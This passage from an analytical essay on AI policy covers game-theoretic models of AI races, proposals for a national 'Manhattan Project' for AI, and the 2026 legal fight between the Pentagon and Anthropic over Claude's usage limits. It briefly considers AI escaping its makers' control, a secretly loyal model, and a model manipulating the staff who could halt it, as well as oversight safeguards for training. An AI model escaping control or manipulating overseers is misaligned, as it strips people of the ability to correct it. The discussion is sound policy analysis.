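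Ordinary regulation might achieve some of this, but Aschenbrenner thinks it would be too slow. He imagines officials using ambiguous safety test results to decide whether to delay the next model by three months, just as they learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the last one. He is confident that a government project would handle this better than start-ups would, but not that it would handle it well. He takes the uranium committee's poor performance between 1939 and 1941 as a reason to start early, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that the government would be competent when it was needed.

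### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to examine whether fewer competitors would make an AI race less dangerous. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *m*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

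A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's ability, even their own, and that every team has chosen the same *s*. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* × *e*, so the cut brings

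expected gain = *d* × *s* × *e* / *m*

The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *d* in the cases where the team would have won anyway:

expected loss = *d* / *n*

The teams reach an equilibrium, where nobody benefits from changing course alone, when the two are equal:

*s* = *m* / (*n* × *e*)

Safety can't exceed 1, so the answer is 1 or *m*/(*n* × *e*), whichever is smaller. This matches the paper's result.

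When *m* is 1, five teams with a hostility of 0.2 choose a safety level of 1/(5 × 0.2) = 1, and there is no disaster. Two teams with a hostility of 1 choose 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Two teams stay perfectly safe until their hostility passes 0.5, and at 0.6 the chance of disaster is 17%. Merging American companies could therefore raise the risk if it made the rivalry with China hostile enough.

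The five teams are perfectly safe only when they know neither their own ability nor the others'. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With *m* still at 1, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
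| Five teams, 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |
| Two teams, 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| Two teams, 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge increases risk here because a team that knows it is weak has to cut corners, and a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts them too. But a merger has a similar effect in every column. Going from five teams to two reduces risk or leaves it unchanged if hostility stays at 0.2, but increases risk if hostility rises to 1.

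Armstrong and colleagues recommend both merging teams and building trust between nations. A national project would merge teams but might damage trust between nations. It would also raise the average hostility between competitors, even if no one's attitude changed. Google and OpenAI presumably mind losing to each other less than the US government minds losing to China, so a domestic merger would remove the mildest rivalries and leave the strongest one.

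The percentages depend on simplifying assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a single winner, equal hostility between all teams, and no harm from a loser's careless AI. They also assume that the teams start with the same prospects, although a merged American project would probably be stronger than its rivals. The most hostile team in their model is indifferent between a rival's victory and a disaster, although many people would say that human extinction is much worse than coming second.

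### When catastrophe is worse than losing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that last assumption. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. The key number is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win. For two evenly matched states, when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give these results.

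| Cost of catastrophe, if a safe win is worth 1 | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Both pause, or both race |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

In the middle range, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so. The range moves down if winning matters less. When the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. The thresholds therefore depend on whether the first superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, an assumption that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

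The same formulas cast doubt on the plan to build a big lead and spend it on safety. If one state has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time when both behave alike, it will pause whatever its rival does once it rates the harm of a catastrophe above about 1.4. But the state behind will keep racing until it rates that harm above about 3.6, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. A national project could therefore make America more willing to slow down but China less willing.

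Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The team chose the 15% figure from surveys that they admit are uncertain. They also treat each country as one rational player. But governments face elections, and a president may gain more from announcing a race than from avoiding a disaster that would happen after their term.

### How rivals might respond

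Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main premises of people who want to race to superintelligence: the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this. They argue that racing would still be a mistake. China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, above all if it might disable their nuclear deterrents. They could keep pace with the project if they could spy on it. Otherwise, they would have a reason to attack it before it finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting the leader.

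The United States never attacked Soviet bomb plants in the 1940s, but it hardly knew where they were. A data centre big enough for a national AI project would be easy to find. China could also interfere without firing on America, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war.

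The same premises make loss of control more dangerous. An AI able to defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its own makers if they could not control it. It would probably also have to improve very fast to keep rivals from catching up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. They illustrate a trust dilemma with payoffs like these for one state.

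| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, if *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9

With the chosen payoffs, a government would need only 11% confidence in its rival, but it would need at least 50% if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10. Few American officials would claim that much confidence in China. Katzke and Futerman are right that even a mild preference for restraint makes an agreement possible in principle, but they don't try to settle how likely loss of control is. The trust required depends on how bad each government believes a race would be.

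In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without relying on trust, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to gain AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres, so no state would try. On this view, a Manhattan Project for AI would mainly invite sabotage.

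The proposal resembles nuclear deterrence but depends on different conditions. Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate after an attack, so neither has to strike first. A state that wanted to stop a rival from building superintelligence would have to act first, on uncertain evidence about how close the rival was. Barnett and Scher add that security would have to keep terrorists from stealing the models while still letting rival governments watch and sabotage them. The airtight security that Aschenbrenner wants would remove the visibility that the threat relies on. Barnett and Scher still expect sabotage to slow AI development, but they rate the risk of war as high.

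### Who would control the project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that centralising Western AGI development would probably be harmful, mostly because it would concentrate power, though they stress that they could easily be wrong.

Competition between AI companies protects outsiders. Rival companies have the expertise to notice when one of them misbehaves, and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to earn money, which gives other people access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best models to itself. It would also work closely with the president, which would partly merge the power of AI developers with that of the government. Someone inside the project might train the AI to secretly serve them, and fewer independent experts would be able to find out.

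Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already seize power, and that laws, courts and soldiers' consciences have long prevented it. This is a serious answer, but it depends on a coup needing many people's cooperation. He also points out that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without the staff's help, because AI would have replaced most of them. A general or a president with superintelligence could do the same.

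Gibbons raises a related problem with the nuclear model of command. Polls show that most Americans dislike the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, some members of Congress have proposed limiting it, and a few other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch. The chain of command that Aschenbrenner recommends for AI is therefore already controversial for nuclear weapons. A single project could prevent some public misuse of AI by not releasing its models, but it would also keep their benefits from the public.

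Hadshar and Davidson are less certain about the other effects. Pooling America's chips would speed the project up, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might centralise in response, and do it more efficiently. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them, but it would be a more tempting target. If it were very large, it might also employ more people for spies to approach than the companies do now. They also think that competition can improve safety, for instance when companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

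Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends on some debatable judgements, including that the government could secure several companies as well as one, and that the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who thinks theft or loss of control is much more likely could accept all their arguments about power and still prefer one project. They accept this, and think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

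### Secrecy inside the project

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, has argued that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, because too few outside experts could catch a small closed group's mistakes and the group would have too much power if it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a race would force the builders to work quickly and without public input, so voters could not help decide what the AI should be allowed to do.

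Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could check its calculation about igniting the atmosphere, and its leaders kept quiet about the lack of a German bomb. A secret AI project could have the same problems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) warns AI experts that they too could rush to win a race that exists only in their minds. In a secret project, the few people with access to the intelligence on China would also have budgets that depended on a Chinese threat.

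A project needs some secrets, however, or it loses the security that justified it. It could guard its weights and algorithms while publishing its safety tests and letting outsiders review its decisions to proceed. This would reveal roughly how much progress it had made. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing about rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous, but they also recognise that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build trust. Which effect is larger depends on whether the rivals are trying to reach an agreement, since rivals seeking one need to know what they are agreeing to stop.

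### Seven ways to fail

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development, list the obstacles a national project would face. It could lose its lead to China, start a war, or let dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists. It could run out of computing power, or current methods could fail to produce superintelligence. It could build an AI that nobody can control. It could succeed technically and still gain no decisive advantage, for instance because nuclear deterrence continued to work. The government could also abuse the technology, or be too afraid of abuse to use it.

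A plan with seven hurdles is fragile even if each one looks manageable. If the project had a 90% chance of clearing each, and the chances were independent, it would succeed with probability

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

The hurdles are related, since a project with a larger lead would have more time for safety and a better chance of gaining an advantage. Failing at some would also be worse than failing at others. If progress stalled for lack of chips, the project would waste a lot of taxpayers' money but would not cause a loss of control over AI.

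Several of these failures could happen to private companies too, so the list alone doesn't show that companies should stay in charge. Barnett and Scher compare a national project with an international halt, today's light regulation, and a standoff in which governments threaten sabotage.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
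| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and they reflect the institute's belief that AI built soon would probably escape control whoever built it. But they describe the trade-off well. A national project rates better than the present arrangement on misuse and worse on war and tyranny. It rates the same on loss of control, the risk that worries the institute most.

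In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) suggests why people might underrate such dangers. He argues that popular historical analogies tend to have reassuring endings, such as governments managing the nuclear arms race and the West winning the Cold War. Someone who proposes a new Manhattan Project knows that the first one produced a working bomb and that the world has survived it so far, but the people who started it did not know either of these things.

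### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but describes how to make a government project safer. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed certain dangerous abilities. They would send urgent warnings through a system like CRITIC, which the United States uses to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took from nine and a half hours to less than one.

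Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order an immediate halt.

The project would be harder to restart than to stop. A board of civilian technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would vote before training began, after the first main stage, before anyone used the model inside the project, and whenever the model was to get access to new systems. Each time, the developers would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone yet knows how to produce such evidence for very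 advanced models, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

Other features would help the project change course. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks would not also be measuring them. A second team would prepare for crises with foreign governments. A third would develop ways to verify an international agreement, perhaps with controls built into the chips.

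These proposals address several failures from nuclear history. Hastings-Woodhouse would copy a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure that lets employees take safety disagreements to a panel outside their chain of command, and would let a representative speak for them so they can stay anonymous. Such a procedure could have helped Bernice Eddy, whose superiors did not pass on her warning about Cutter's polio vaccine. The power to stop work would also have helped at Mayak, where workers hid their mistakes from managers.

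The board is the most important safeguard and probably the most vulnerable. The Atomic Energy Commission also had an expert safety panel, but approved the reactor near Detroit despite the panel's doubts. Binding authority would prevent that, as long as the board stayed independent. But the Supreme Court has affirmed the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies, so a president who wanted to win a race might be able to dismiss board members who voted to pause. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power. Nobody has given a convincing answer, though the best available one is to keep some power outside the project.

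One proposal is for the project to do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Another is for the companies to stay separate but need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. A third would require the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, to limit how far it could pull ahead. This would keep power more evenly spread, but each sale would give spies another place to steal the weights from.

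### Apollo and international ownership

The Apollo programme, which landed Americans on the Moon in 1969, is the other common model for a national AI project. Barnett and Scher note that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about half a percent of American GDP at their peak, and that both aimed to gain or display dominance over other nations. But a civilian agency ran Apollo in public, mostly through private contractors. When a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967, Congress held open hearings and the agency redesigned the spacecraft.

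An Apollo-style AI programme could pursue the public benefits of AI openly, with a clear goal and ample funding. The Genesis Mission is closer to this model than to the Manhattan Project, to which Trump compared it. However, an Apollo-style programme would do little about the problems that led people to propose centralisation. Apollo had no equivalent of model weights, which a spy could copy, and a Moon landing posed little threat to the Soviet Union. An open programme to build superintelligence would alarm rivals about as much as a secret one and would be easier to steal from.

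International versions of these proposals are meant to alarm other countries less. Aschenbrenner proposes two levels of cooperation. Democratic allies would pool their resources, as Churchill and Roosevelt did for the bomb in the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. Other countries, including non-democracies, would give up their own projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the allies would not use superintelligence to attack them. This resembles the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but China would have to accept permanent inferiority in something its government considers vital. Soviet leaders rejected the Baruch Plan partly for that reason.

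In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further and proposed a multinational consortium whose members would build advanced AI together. If the consortium included China and was the only project, nobody would have a rival to beat, which would remove the incentive to race in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The members would still have to decide who controlled the AI they built, and the concentration of power that worries Hadshar and Davidson would become global.

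Any of these agreements would need a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to stay separate from the rest of the economy. That may be true of an enormous dedicated data centre, but it is less clearly true of today's companies, which use the same kinds of chips, and often the same buildings, to train their most advanced models and to serve ordinary customers. Moving all frontier work into a few declared sites would make inspection easier, so a national project could help prepare for an international agreement, but it could also give the government running it a lead that it no longer wanted to give up in negotiations.

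## The 2026 fight over who controls private AI

Plans for a single AI project mostly assume that companies will hand over their work more or less willingly. In 2026 the American government fought one company over two contract clauses, a much narrower issue.

### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI picks and attacks targets by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see what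 the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical way to enforce these two limits. Officials did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time and gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In the autumn of 2025, officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

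On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even outside defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

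The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In court papers he said the company's leaders had told officials to call for permission if they needed an exception to the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

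The Pentagon had a reasonable motive for finding another supplier, because no commander wants to have to call one in the middle of a battle. The fear of sabotage is harder to believe. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

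| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotaging or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
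| Free speech claim | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The courts disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over Claude after delivering it to the Pentagon. In California, Judge Rita Lin relied on undisputed evidence that the model does not change after delivery, that Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

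Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), considered future versions of Claude. Anthropic trains each new version to refuse certain tasks, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority added that Claude had already refused some requests from government users. Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

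Both accounts of the technology are right. Anthropic cannot stop Claude in the middle of an operation, but it does shape what the next version will do. Every AI company does this, which is the weakness in the majority's reading. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. CCIA is a technology trade body that supported Anthropic in court, but its complaint is fair. On this definition, a supplier that openly enforces the terms of its licence can count as a security risk, along with a spy who hides malicious code.

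Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She thought Congress had been worried about deceptive, deliberately subversive acts, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also finds that the law's history in Congress counts against the majority.

The majority had a good argument on free speech, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years and still won its contract, and the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected the new term. That refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It explains less well why Hegseth also tried to stop Pentagon contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, which Lin found the law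 did not allow. She also pointed out that Michael's memorandum had counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it.

The appeals judges deferred more to the Pentagon from the start. In April they refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the supply of military AI during a war. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, made a similar case against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that if Claude did not meet the Pentagon's needs,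 the Pentagon could stop buying it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The two rulings don't conflict because they apply different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the narrower law. The 2018 label therefore still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin's ruling set aside the broader ban on contractors. After the August decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

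On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

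### If a company had built the bomb

Some commentators thought the contract distracted from the bigger question of whether any state would let a private company own something as powerful as a nuclear weapon. Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that the United States would have every incentive to destroy a company that had nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to its military. In a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, Thompson wrote that either Anthropic could accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. Amodei had compared AI with nuclear weapons in his own warnings, and Thompson used the comparison against him. Gruber broadly agreed that elected leaders should set defence policy, but noted that Congress was absent from the affair.

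Torenberg (2026), who works for the technology venture capital firm a16z, made the same argument as a story in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*. In it, President Truman is facing an invasion of Japan in mid-1945, with enormous expected casualties. Robert Oppenheimer, who runs a private company, calls to say he has tested an atomic bomb and has two more ready. Truman wants to buy them, but the company's board will not let him use them on cities. It offers a demonstration somewhere uninhabited, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it over any population centre. The company keeps its own arsenal and can override the switch.

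Torenberg admits that Truman's best response is not obvious. But he thinks people who object to the government taking control have to explain why somebody else deserves that power.

This is a fair challenge, and the story fits AI companies uncomfortably well in one respect, because they do keep stronger models than the ones they sell. But in the story Truman has only one supplier, while Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others. The imaginary company also refuses to allow the use Truman most wants, whereas Anthropic permitted nearly everything the Pentagon did with Claude. The story would fit better if one company were far ahead of its rivals, because the government would then have to accept its terms or go without. Thompson wrote that current models were obviously not powerful enough to rival the military, so his argument was mostly about the future.

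DuPont set terms for its work on the bomb, but those terms covered how the company made plutonium and gave it no say over what the Army did with the plutonium.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, made two objections to Thompson in March. Wiblin (2026) accepted that powerful governments often crush companies that defy them, but he thought Thompson had wrongly treated a prediction that a government will do something as a reason to think it should.

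Wiblin also doubted that fear of a private superweapon explained the government's actions. A government with that fear would worry about the whole industry, and looser contracts with OpenAI or xAI would not reduce the danger. Such a government would try to stop designs from leaking to China, ask Congress for new laws and keep AI researchers on its side. The Pentagon did little of this and punished only the company that had been most active in warning about the danger.

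That description fit events in March, but it is now out of date. Officials have since begun reviewing unreleased models from several companies, and they reportedly asked two of the companies to pause codebreaking research. These actions are much closer to what Wiblin said a frightened government would do. They make Thompson's prediction look better than it did in the spring, but they don't make the treatment of Anthropic any easier to justify.

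### Who builds it and who decides its use

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Torenberg's firm, complained that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin replied that people care about how a government uses its control as well as whether it has any. Someone can want officials to inspect the training of dangerous models without wanting them to use those models to watch the whole population.

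Control over development covers who may train a model, how fast and with what precautions, while control over use covers what its owner or customer may do with it afterwards. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" was entirely about use. It would not have slowed training, made model weights more secure or let inspectors into laboratories, so it would not have reduced proliferation or the risk of accidents during development. It mattered mainly for the risk of abuse of power.

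Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes weapons, defended the Pentagon's position on democratic grounds. Even a rule against targeting civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and Luckey thinks elected leaders should decide, not executives. Wiblin granted that this might be a good reason to end the contract, but he objected to forcing a company to do work it considers wrong. He cited a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favour company restrictions on military use as to favour unrestricted use.

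The word "lawful" may also offer less protection than it seems to. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that a company could not easily challenge an illegal order in court, because almost everything about it would be classified. He preferred the Defense Production Act to the supply-chain label because officials using it would have to compel the company openly and take the blame. But he thought the Pentagon should have changed suppliers instead, although this would have been a nuisance because Anthropic was already connected to its classified systems.

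Development and use are harder to separate for AI than they were for the bomb. Plutonium had no built-in limits on where it could be used, but training makes a language model more likely to comply with some requests than others, so the company that builds it has already made some decisions about its use. A government that insists on unlimited use may eventually have to demand a say in training too. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about future versions of Claude already suggests this could happen.

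### The remedies on offer

Several writers went beyond the contract and argued about who should control the whole industry. Ackerman wants the government to seize the companies without paying for them (*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, 2026). Schneier and Sanders would nationalize them only if they fail financially (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects government ownership of any kind (*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In November, Amodei proposed a regulator with the power to stop dangerous training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

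| Proposal | Form of control | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | Nationalisation by seizure | The state monopoly of 1946 |
| Schneier and Sanders | Nationalisation after a market failure | National laboratories and public power utilities |
| Amodei | Licensing, with inspectors on site | Nuclear power after Three Mile Island |
| Hegseth's contract term | Contracting | Wartime weapons plants |
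| Thierer, R Street Institute | General laws and taxes | Encryption after 2000 |

Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to take AI from the billionaires who control it, whom he considers untrustworthy. The comparison with 1946 is imperfect because the government had paid for the bomb factories and already owned them when Congress created its monopoly. The Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, so a seizure without compensation would probably fail in court. Ackerman mentions that France paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. There is also a political difficulty, because Ackerman worries about how deeply AI companies have embedded themselves in the security state, yet nationalisation would give their models to the same officials who demanded unrestricted use of Claude.

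Schneier and Sanders favour public ownership for a different reason. They doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic can make a lasting profit, because frontier models are very expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly behind. Under their proposal, if investors gave up, the government would split the companies in two. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress, and the data centres would become regulated utilities, perhaps with local or regional owners. Staff would be paid in line with the civil service, and the laboratories would aim for useful public services instead of AGI.

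This plan could make AI cheaper and more open, and abandoning the pursuit of AGI might ease the race among American developers. But it would do little about proliferation. If free models are only months behind, public ownership of two American companies would not keep dangerous abilities away from anybody. The new agencies would also need an outside regulator, because the weapons plants showed the risk of letting a public laboratory inspect itself. And the plan depends on a collapse that had not happened by December 2026.

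Milder forms of ownership have attracted more powerful supporters. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each big AI company. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites reports that Trump administration officials have held early talks with companies about shares or profit-sharing. Thierer calls this "soft" nationalisation and opposes it as firmly as the "hard" kind. He thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technical ideas to support, and that competition is a better way to find out what works.

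The bomb's history supports both sides of that argument. The wartime project tried several enrichment methods under a single command, but the Atomic Energy Commission's later monopoly neglected the centrifuge. Thierer could also cite the trouble the Commission had in both promoting and regulating the same technology. A government that owned half of OpenAI would face a similar conflict, because it would lose money whenever it delayed one of the company's models.

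His alternatives, broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, suit harms that people can notice and correct. They would do less about a model that escapes its developer's control or leaks before anyone sells it, because a general rule about products would come too late.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei's plan would apply earlier. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators in their laboratories. The government could block training it judged too dangerous. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

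The evaluators would resemble the inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at every plant after Three Mile Island. The power to block training goes further than most product inspection, with good reason, since a thief can copy a model that the company has never released. But nuclear inspectors have instruments and decades of operating records. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a new AI system is safe to build, so the regulator would often have to rely on judgement to decide whether to stop a very expensive project.

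In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Suspicion is sensible when established rivals agree on how the government should regulate them. But a company that only wanted protection from newcomers would have little reason to let officials halt its own training. A better test of Sacks's charge would be whether the law exempts small developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

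Ackerman attacks Anthropic for wanting too little regulation. He writes that a draft bill the company supports would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, which he describes as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair, because ordinary negligence law would still apply below the threshold. The thresholds do leave a large gap, though. A regulator using them could have acted on a danger as large as Cutter's polio vaccine, but might have had to ignore one the size of Three Mile Island, where nobody died and the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

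Anthropic's own experience suggests a more serious objection, that officials could use a law meant to block dangerous training as leverage in contract disputes. In their dispute with Anthropic, they used a law that the company and Judge Henderson understood as a defence against hostile actors, and an appeals court agreed that its wording was broad enough to cover an American company. An official who wanted a company to accept "any lawful use" could hint that its next model might have trouble getting approval. This would be a stronger threat than the supply-chain label because it would affect all of the company's customers.

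Congress could make this harder by defining the dangers narrowly, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and giving companies a quick appeal. It could also keep the regulator separate from the departments that buy AI. None of these protections would be complete while the president can dismiss the regulator's leaders.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump took a different step on 4 October, when he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Outsiders can't easily tell what the task force has done since. A presidential task force cannot license AI companies unless a law authorizes it to, so this one may mainly coordinate agencies that already have their own powers.

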